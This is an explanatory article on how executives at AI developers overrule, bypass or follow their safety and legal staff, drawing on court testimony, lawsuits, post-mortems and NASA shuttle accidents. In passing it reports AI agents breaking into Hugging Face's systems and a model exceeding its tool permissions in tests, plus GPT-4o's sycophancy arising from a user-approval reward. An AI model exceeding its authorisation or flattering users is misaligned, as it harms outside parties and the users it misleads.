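# Independence of In-House Safety and Legal Staff at AI Developers from Executive Override

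## What independence and executive override mean inside an AI developer

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers and lawyers to warn them when a model, release or policy is dangerous or unlawful. The executives who receive these warnings can usually overrule them. How much protection these staff have, and should have, became a public question in 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. The researchers called the stated reasons a pretext, which OpenAI denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

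### The people and the offices above them

Safety staff are the employees who assess or reduce the risks of a developer's models, rather than build or sell them. Before a release, they test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit or guiding someone towards a biological weapon. They attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold, which the industry calls red-teaming. They also compare their results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do when they appear. The work usually ends in a report with a recommendation. But the people who develop a model often run its evaluations too, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023).

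In-house counsel are lawyers employed by the company they advise, under a general counsel or chief legal officer. Before a release, they check whether it complies with privacy, copyright, consumer and AI law, and they review the company's public claims about safety for anything a regulator could call misleading.

The company pays all of these people. A chief executive runs it from day to day and answers to a board of directors. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. The board can replace the chief executive, but directors who are not executives work part-time, and Schuett points out that they depend on the executives for information about risk. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains that a board can also hand almost all of its authority to a committee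 of its own members, and some developers have a safety committee.

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a form Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company ultimately serve the stockholders' financial interests. Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance those interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes this structure as giving the board "legal latitude."

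The statute gives directors of a public benefit corporation latitude. A director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public purpose. A balancing decision satisfies the director's duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that a Delaware court first ruled on these directors' duties in July 2026, in a dispute over a financing, and dismissed the claims. The board can therefore delay a profitable model for the sake of safety with little legal risk from its stockholders. This statute also gives anyone other than stockholders little means to challenge the board for releasing a risky model.

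### The forms of override

An executive override is a decision by senior management that sets aside, bypasses or pre-empts the judgement of safety or legal staff. The term implies no blame, since the staff's judgement may have been wrong.

The plainest form of override is open overruling, in which an executive hears the staff's conclusion and decides otherwise. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, two OpenAI employees allege that they warned executives about weak monitoring of models under test and were told that the tests had to go ahead to keep the release on time. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes any security concern seriously.

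An executive can also bypass the review, which leaves no conclusion to overrule. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. This is a wider group than the safety staff of the largest AI developers. A few described product teams that settled ethical questions without consulting them, and one said that launch dates were sometimes kept secret.

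A review can also go ahead on partial or false information. One interviewee's team had no access to an interface that behaved like the finished product, and had to write scripts to scrape its output. This may have been neglect, but a reviewer often cannot tell neglect from intent. Executives can mislead the board as well as the reviewers. The OpenAI directors who removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. However, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the affair remains contested and that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

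A team can be free to say what it likes about its work and still lack the time or staff to finish it. The interviewee who described the scraping scripts also recalled having three months before a major launch and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That employer had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. OpenAI employees made a similar complaint about the testing of the company's GPT-4o model in 2024, and OpenAI denied cutting corners, according to Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*.

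Reorganisation is the hardest form of override to judge from outside, because the same change can strengthen a safety team or neutralise it. OpenAI has dissolved several separate safety teams and moved some of their work closer to the people who build the models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* notes that staff who work alongside developers can catch problems early, while a separate team can act as a counterweight. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) offers some evidence for embedding staff with developers. Its interviewees said that product teams often consulted them only at the end of development, for example after a model had finished training. A chief executive who merges the safety team into the product group may therefore be fixing this problem or removing an obstacle, and outsiders cannot tell which from the organisation chart.

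The last form of override is dismissal, which removes the person along with their judgement and can frighten colleagues. The three researchers who left OpenAI in 2026 warned of that effect. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it has never terminated anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

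When executives openly overrule a recommendation, the records show both the recommendation and the decision against it. The other forms of override mostly prevent the recommendation from being clear, timely or written at all. A company with no recorded overrulings may therefore have executives who listen to its safety team, or a safety team that has learned to keep some recommendations out of writing.

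### Four parts of independence

Independent judgement means forming and stating a professional conclusion whose content is not in the hands of those it may inconvenience. To do that inside a company, and to have it matter, a person needs several things that employers grant separately:

- freedom to reach a conclusion, so that no manager dictates or edits the finding;
- access to information, meaning the model, the test logs, the incident reports and enough time to study them;
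- security of position, so that pay, budget and continued employment do not hang on the answer;
- authority over the decision, so that a "no" stops the release.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) makes a similar division, into information, authority, independence and time. It most strongly emphasizes the difference between recommending a stop and ordering one. It also cites NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. That is a demanding standard, but it covers only how the team forms its judgement, and the paper does not describe the team as having the power to decide.

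In this hypothetical case, a developer's safety team is independent but has no authority to stop a release. The team has had the finished model and all the logs for a month. Its head serves a fixed term that only the board can shorten, and no manager sees the team's report before it is final. In 9 of 40 trials with the safeguards switched on, the model writes a working attack on a water plant's control software. The team recommends a six-week delay to repair the filter. The chief executive reads the whole report and asks sensible questions, but releases the model on schedule because a competitor is about to launch.

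Nobody pressed, deceived or punished the team, and probably nobody broke a rule. The passages of OpenAI's framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) make the chief executive or a delegate responsible for all final deployment decisions and for resourcing the safety work. The team's freedom, access and security produced an accurate written finding and a named person who chose to disregard it. That could matter a good deal if a board or a court asks questions later, but it does not protect the water plant.

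Removing a different part of independence changes the failure. Without security, the head of the team might have written "some residual risk" and left out the number. Without access, the team might have tested an older version and cleared the model in good faith, even if it had a veto.

### The argument for independence, and its weak points

The usual case for protecting safety staff runs roughly as follows.

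1. Safety staff see a model's risks before the people who decide on its release.
2. Those people, the executives, gain from releasing it.
3. People who gain from a release discount warnings against it.
4. So a company that lets executives control the warnings, and the people who give them, will release models that it should have held back.

There is some evidence for the first premise. Two people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that problems widely reported after a generative AI launch had been known inside the company beforehand, but nobody had made fixing them a priority. However, people can see a sign of danger without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Sometimes the builders see the result first because they ran the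 test. The premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that the earliest evidence is inside the company, with people well below the chief executive. That is as much a reason to give safety staff access as to give them protection.

Executives also lose from a bad release, which counts against the second premise. Schuett himself gives the example of Alphabet, whose shares fell 9%, about $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because, according to its head of safety systems, the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation. But the Bard loss came from a fault that anyone could see within days, and OpenAI made its decision after a summer of embarrassing incidents. Harm that arrives slowly,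 or falls on strangers who cannot trace it to the company, puts much less pressure on a chief executive.

Schuett gives the reasoning for the third premise. A pause is extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and they may play down a worrying test result without noticing. He infers this from incentives and does not measure how often it happens. A safety team can also have a reason to warn too much, if it takes the blame for every accident but never for withholding a useful product. Many warnings about AI are speculative, and some deserve less weight. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about badly designed accountability with the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients.

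If all three premises hold, executives should not be able to edit safety staff's warnings, withhold the resources needed to produce them, or punish staff for giving them. Justifying a veto for safety staff requires a further premise, that executives who hear an honest warning will still give it too little weight. Even then, the veto could go to a board committee or an outside body instead.

The opposing argument is that accountable executives should decide. A release involves benefits to users, revenue, legal exposure and the behaviour of competitors, and safety staff study only some of these. Many safety-minded employees seem to accept this. Nine of the 26 interviewees saw their main value as supplying good analysis and doubted that they had the background to make the final decision, although some may have adapted to having no say. The board can dismiss a chief executive who decides badly,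 and stockholders can replace the board, but nobody outside the company can remove a safety researcher who blocks a good product. *The Delaware Way* also sets out the principle that courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully.

The strength of this argument depends on whom the executives answer to. The chief executive answers to the board and the board to the stockholders, but Section 365 does not make any of them answerable to the people a model might injure. It also provides that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, so some directors who are biased under the second premise are legally disinterested. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that one named person should own each decision, but they add that having to explain a decision is not accountability unless the explanation can lead to consequences. A more modest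 reply is that executives can keep the power to decide without controlling the safety team's warnings. Delaware's protection covers directors only when their decisions are informed, so a board has a selfish reason to want the safety team's findings unedited.

### Lawyers have a profession behind them

In-house lawyers have a stronger basis for resisting executives than safety researchers do. Lawyers are licensed and have enforceable professional duties that an employer's instructions do not cancel. Safety researchers have no licence, and no professional body can discipline them for burying a finding. If a manager asks a researcher to soften the wording of a finding, the researcher can cite only their conscience and perhaps a company policy.

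One interviewee advised using the legal department as arbitrator, because a single lawyer who says that regulation requires something "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Part of that influence comes from the law behind the advice rather than the lawyer's licence, so it is probably weaker where no statute covers the danger.

A professional licence does not make in-house lawyers fully independent of their employer. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010), a company wanted to keep two e-mails with its in-house lawyer from competition investigators, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it. The court held that in-house lawyers, despite their professional obligations, are less independent than outside lawyers because they depend economically on their employer and cannot ignore its commercial strategies. The ruling concerned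 only legal privilege in EU competition investigations. But safety researchers depend on their employer's salary in the same way, and they lack the professional obligations that the court found insufficient to make in-house lawyers as independent as outside ones.

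## Cases in which safety advice was overruled, bypassed or followed

### The model that the lawyers had supposedly exempted

A false report that a company's lawyers approved a decision can end internal debate about it, just as real approval can. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, has accused Sam Altman of falsely telling her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board.

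OpenAI shared this board, which is separate from its board of directors, with Microsoft, a major investor. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or any later deployment.

Murati gave her account in a sworn video deposition, which a federal court in Oakland, California, played on 6 May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she said she then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing." She said that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board. She answered "No" when a lawyer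 asked whether Altman had told her the truth.

If Murati is right, this was an attempted bypass, and it failed because she checked with the general counsel. She was senior enough to do that and to send the model for review whatever the answer. A junior researcher told the same thing by the chief executive would probably have considered the matter settled.

Kwon may instead have given Altman a hedged opinion about whether the thresholds applied, which Altman misremembered as a flat exemption. Murati called the difference between the two men a "misalignment". Both Peters and Ratnam (2026), in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*, give Kwon's side only through Murati, without his exact words, so the evidence that Altman lied, rather than made a mistake, is largely her judgement of him. She had other reasons for that judgement. She complained that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another,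 according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts that when asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always".

Murati's testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk, whose side used her testimony, runs another. But she testified under penalty of perjury and did not present herself as Altman's enemy. She called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had a hard job and wanted him to lead clearly without undermining her. She also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the directors removed him in November 2023, and that she had pressed them for a fuller justification.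 This makes her account of the conversation with Kwon more believable. People who cite her as a witness that Altman recklessly endangered the public are claiming more than she did.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Peters identifies Murati's model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. If it was GPT-4 Turbo, Molo's version contradicts hers, because she says the review took place. Molo described his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, and asked him to assume that it was true. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of a board's duties is sensible, but it isn't evidence that Altman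 did what Molo alleged.

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. Axios also reports this general denial, but neither article records an answer about the legal department.

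The verdict for OpenAI did not resolve Murati's accusation against Altman either. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline, and they did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune reports. She had earlier refused to throw the case out on the same ground because the two sides disputed when the alleged breach had happened, according to the Daily Journal. Even a ruling on the merits might not have resolved Murati's accusation, since Musk's claim was about a charity's mission and her evidence was about one conversation.

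### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, before Murati's dispute with Altman, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation of the episode by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The public heard of GPT-4 only in March 2023, when Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it for five weeks, according to Fortune (2023).

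It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam also writes that Microsoft did not disclose it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI having advised against it. Both could be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if Microsoft asked for an opinion and then did not mention that it had ignored the advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up. That would be a serious omission if he knew, but the summary does not say clearly whether he did. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored."

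Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. This admission makes the case one of the best established of its kind, at least on the central fact. The account of OpenAI's advice still depends on the magazine's reporting.

In 2023, Microsoft wrote that it had put several frontier models, "including GPT-4", through its Deployment Safety Board's review. That may well be true of the version it launched worldwide, even if an earlier test skipped the review. Outsiders who relied on the statement could not have learned of such a test and would have concluded that the process had worked. Semafor, however, complained that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it had tested its chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

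The test does not seem to have done much damage. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dissolved her team in 2024, raised the test at the Musk trial. According to CryptoRank, a secondary source, the model posed no major risk, but she was concerned about the precedent and wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". In November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the exchange, though the chatbot's reply resembled those that alarmed many users of the new Bing three months later. Nothing in the post shows that GPT-4 wrote those words, so they should not be counted as harm from the missing review, but they do suggest that a review might have found something.

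People were using the model through a live search engine, and the agreed thresholds covered deployments as well as releases, although Microsoft could perhaps argue that a small test is not a release. The more general difficulty is that Microsoft made the decision and was outside the authority of the OpenAI staff who gave the advice. Better job security for those staff, or a direct line to OpenAI's directors, would not have stopped Microsoft, which had both the model and the search engine. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes the incident as one of the red flags behind the directors' brief removal of Altman in November 2023. If so, the incident had a larger effect on OpenAI's management than on Microsoft.

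### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI reviewed an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and released it despite hearing a doubt about it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own post-mortem, describes the case. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

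The fault came from training, in which OpenAI adjusts a model by rewarding some answers over others. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. But some expert testers, employees who talk to each candidate model at length, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, so it could not quantify their concern. The company launched based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

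OpenAI's admission is unusually solid evidence of an override because it went against the company's own interest. The override was rather mild, though. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI does not describe them as recommending against the release. A company would release very little if it stopped every update that made someone uneasy. The post-mortem uses "we" throughout, so it is unclear who weighed the doubts against the numbers and whether anyone argued about the decision.

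Even so, the testers' unease deserved more weight than it got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by asking whether users approved. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both, so the good trial result added little reassurance. The testers' opinion was vague, but they were judging something other than user approval, so it was the evidence least likely to have the same flaw as the training.

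OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April 2025, within days of releasing it. It promised to build tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a qualitative judgement. This gives testers a recognised basis for objecting, but managers can still favour quantitative results over testers' judgement, as they did that April.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

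New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over the safety of children on its platforms and obtained internal messages about its AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can hold romantic conversations. Reuters reported on the resulting court filings in January 2026. The state alleges that Meta, driven by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable safeguards for minors.

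According to the filings, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote in early 2024 that he did not think it advisable or defensible to offer adults romantic companions that posed as minors. Another employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a control that would let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the managers responsible for generative AI had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. Notes of a February 2024 meeting record that Zuckerberg wanted a less restrictive policy than his staff had proposed.

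Meta replied that the attorney general had selected documents to give a false picture. Its spokesman said the documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters. This answers part of the allegation. Zuckerberg may have accepted the limit on explicit content but refused the parental control, in which case both sides are quoting the documents accurately.

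The documents that Reuters described share a weakness with Murati's story, because they give Zuckerberg's position through other people's notes and messages. Managers who want to end a discussion have a reason to say that the chief executive has already decided, just as a chief executive can say that the lawyers have. Murati could check with Kwon, but an employee several levels below Zuckerberg usually cannot check with him. The messages are therefore fairly good evidence that staff requested a safeguard and somebody senior refused it, but weaker evidence of how much Zuckerberg himself knew about the objections.

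An earlier Reuters investigation, from August 2025, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved internal chatbot standards that allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. At least some of these employees had the job of objecting to such rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them after the reporters asked about them. The employees may have believed that the rules were acceptable, or they may have approved them because they had learned what their superiors would tolerate. Their approval doesn't show which explanation is correct, and only the second would be a failure of independence.

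In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls. Staff had allegedly asked for such a version about two years earlier. The suspension followed press investigations and came as the New Mexico trial approached.

### Warnings that executives followed

The clearest contrasting case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026 but held back in September because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation. When acting as an agent in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the permission it had been given to use certain tools and systems for a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer had also exceeded their permissions, in that case with real victims.

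OpenAI gave up the launch of a new version of its flagship model because of its own tests, before any customer could be harmed. This was an expensive decision, and it is evidence against the claim that commercial pressure always wins at AI developers. It also compares well with the GPT-4o decision, in which OpenAI gave more weight to positive user data than to its testers' doubts.

But the September 2026 case is not a clean test of independence, because the safety staff had results on a type of behaviour that had already embarrassed the company, whereas the testers in April 2025 had only a feeling. Executives may have become more willing to listen, or the evidence may have been harder to dismiss. They may also have wanted to hold the model back themselves. An adviser's independence matters most when the recipient would prefer different advice, and OpenAI's explanation does not establish that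 anyone did.

The same uncertainty applies to a smaller delay in July 2025, when Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model the following month. The announcement does not show whether safety staff asked for the delay or management saw the problem unprompted.

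Murati's account may be the better example of resistance that worked. If it is accurate, Altman, the chief executive, was content for the model to skip the review, another executive disagreed, and the review took place. Critics usually cite the episode as evidence against OpenAI. It may reflect badly on Altman, but it is more encouraging about the review process, although the review took place only because Murati was suspicious enough to make enquiries.

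### Why the cases give no rate of override

None of these cases came to light through routine disclosure of what safety staff had recommended. Murati testified because Musk sued. New Mexico's lawyers also obtained the Meta messages through a lawsuit, and as litigants they had every reason to pick out the damaging ones. The Indian test became public because reporters pursued it. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had noticed the fault, and it presented the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a decision that reflected well on the company.

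Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since both lawsuits forced the companies to disclose material they had kept private. But a lawsuit requires a plaintiff with money and a legal claim, and most disagreements about a model's safety involve neither.

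The public record can overstate how often executives overrule safety objections, because people who were overruled have a reason to talk, especially after they leave. Those whose objections succeeded have little to complain about, and confidentiality rules usually discourage them from describing the danger they averted. Suppose that safety staff at one developer raise 40 serious objections in a year, of which executives accept 30 and overrule 10. If outsiders hear about three of the overruled objections and one of the accepted ones, the public record will show executives overruling 75% of objections, when the true figure is 25%.

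At a second developer, staff also raise 40 objections, but executives overrule 38 of them. The staff are frightened, so only three of these cases leak, and the company publicises one of the two objections it accepted. Outsiders again see three overrulings and one success, so they could not use press coverage to distinguish these two very different companies. Counting the public cases more carefully would not help, because outsiders do not know how likely each kind of case is to become public.

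The record looks fuller than it is because many articles repeat the same cases, such as the Indian test. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long collection of concerns about OpenAI that two watchdog groups assembled from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The collection is useful for finding material, but much of that material had already appeared in the press, and it comes mostly from sources where people air complaints.

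Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, provide some evidence about cases that never become public. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that until their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. Their grievance against the company makes this praise more credible, although the praise also supports their argument that the norms changed suddenly. If they are right, staff at OpenAI regularly raised concerns, and the few known cases are an unusual sample. They add that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, although OpenAI disputes their account of the firings. If they are right about this too, fewer objections will reach executives and fewer overrulings will reach the press, so the public record could look better even as the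 company's handling of safety concerns got worse.

Cases are also more likely to become known when the warning proves right. OpenAI wrote a post-mortem on GPT-4o because the testers' unease turned out to be justified. Companies do not publish post-mortems on updates that felt slightly off to someone but worked well. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often safety staff are right, as well as how often executives ignore them. The Indian test is a partial exception, since people remember it as a breach of procedure even though the model apparently did little harm.

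None of this weakens the individual cases. One well-documented override proves that overrides happen, and Microsoft and OpenAI have each admitted to one, although the GPT-4o testers' advice was tentative. The cases also show that an override can happen through a reported legal opinion that nobody has seen, a partner company that ignores the shared procedure, or a user metric that outweighs a vague but sound doubt. Measuring how often overrides happen would require a complete log of staff objections, including those that executives accepted, which someone outside the company could check.

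The cases are also a poor basis for ranking companies. OpenAI appears in most of them, partly because Elon Musk, a hostile co-founder, sued it and partly because it published its own mistake. Musk's company xAI appears in none. Yet TechCrunch reports that Campbell, a witness for Musk's side, conceded under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

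## To whom safety staff report

Mira Murati could check Sam Altman's account of the legal advice partly because he was her only superior. Most safety staff have several managers between them and the chief executive. This reporting line can change what they conclude about a model even if nobody tells them what to conclude.

### How a manager shapes a finding

A safety researcher's manager usually rates the researcher's work, and the rating affects pay and promotion. If the same manager has to release the model by a certain date, a warning makes the manager's job harder, and the researcher knows it. Many test results can be honestly described in two ways, and even without a threat, the researcher will be tempted to choose the wording more likely to earn a good rating.

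Managers also control the safety team's money and time. Safety research on large models needs computing power that could otherwise go to training the next product. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) recounts that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that his team had been "struggling for compute". A team short of computing power produces fewer findings, so executives rarely need to overrule it. A manager who sets a launch date three weeks away also limits how many tests the team can run.

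Warnings can also weaken as they pass up through layers of management. Suppose three managers stand between an evaluator and the chief executive, and each passes on a serious warning at full strength 80% of the time. The chief executive gets the full warning only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), although no single manager has suppressed very much. Some filtering is necessary, since a chief executive would not have time to read every doubt raised in the company.

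Managers can also filter what the company publishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on risks the company could publish. This is one former employee's account, and any company checks what it publishes. But a researcher who expects the communications staff to object may choose a different topic.

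Auditors distinguish a person's administrative reporting line, which leads to whoever approves their holidays and expenses, from their functional line, which leads to whoever sets their remit, budget and pay and can remove them. A safety researcher could sit among the model builders, report to a research manager on everyday matters, and still have a functional line to the board. An organisation chart with one line per person can't show this arrangement.

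### The Challenger decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints between the booster's segments would seal too slowly in the cold to contain the hot gas. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and gas had leaked past the first seal, so the engineers recommended not flying below that temperature. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, backed them in a telephone conference with NASA.

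The managers responsible for the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to this advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy said that the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty.

During the break, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson went through their case again, and gave up when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, would decide, and the engineers had no vote. When Lund hesitated, Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then agreed to launch. Thiokol returned to the call, dropped the temperature limit and recommended going ahead, and NASA asked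 for the recommendation in writing. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The engineers remained free to reach their own conclusion, which they stated, repeated and never withdrew. Lund, who was at the top of their reporting line and answered to Mason, gave in to the pressure. Marshall's managers then failed to tell the officials who gave the final approval that the engineers had objected.

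The engineers' evidence was weaker than many retellings suggest. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so their charts did not show a clear effect of temperature. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger and said only that the cold was "away from goodness". The commission later also counted the flights without damage, which nobody had done that night. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

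The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol, engineers included, had spent years redefining O-ring damage as acceptable. In her account, the managers that night followed the usual rules for weighing evidence and did not knowingly gamble with lives. If she is right, a better reporting line for the engineers would have come too late to fix much of the problem. An outsider might still have asked for the missing chart. But nobody invited a safety official to the call, and Marshall's safety staff reported to the managers whose work they checked.

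### NASA's technical authority

NASA responded by creating a safety office at its headquarters, led by an official who reported to the head of the agency. The office did not control the safety staff who worked on the shuttle day to day, and the shuttle programme still paid for much of their work.

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident's investigators found that managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. Managers had reversed the burden of proof in the same way on the Challenger call.

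The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also independently verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly. Decisions about what counted as an anomaly had been the crucial step in the slow acceptance of O-ring damage and foam strikes. The investigators wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

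NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to named specialists. From 2006 it had separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Many of the people in these roles work at the same centres as the projects they check, but their funding comes from outside those projects. If a technical authority and a project manager disagree, they take the dispute to the next level of both reporting chains, and either can keep appealing, up to the NASA administrator.

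The arrangement soon had a public test. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not press the matter because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and came home safely, but the safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly.

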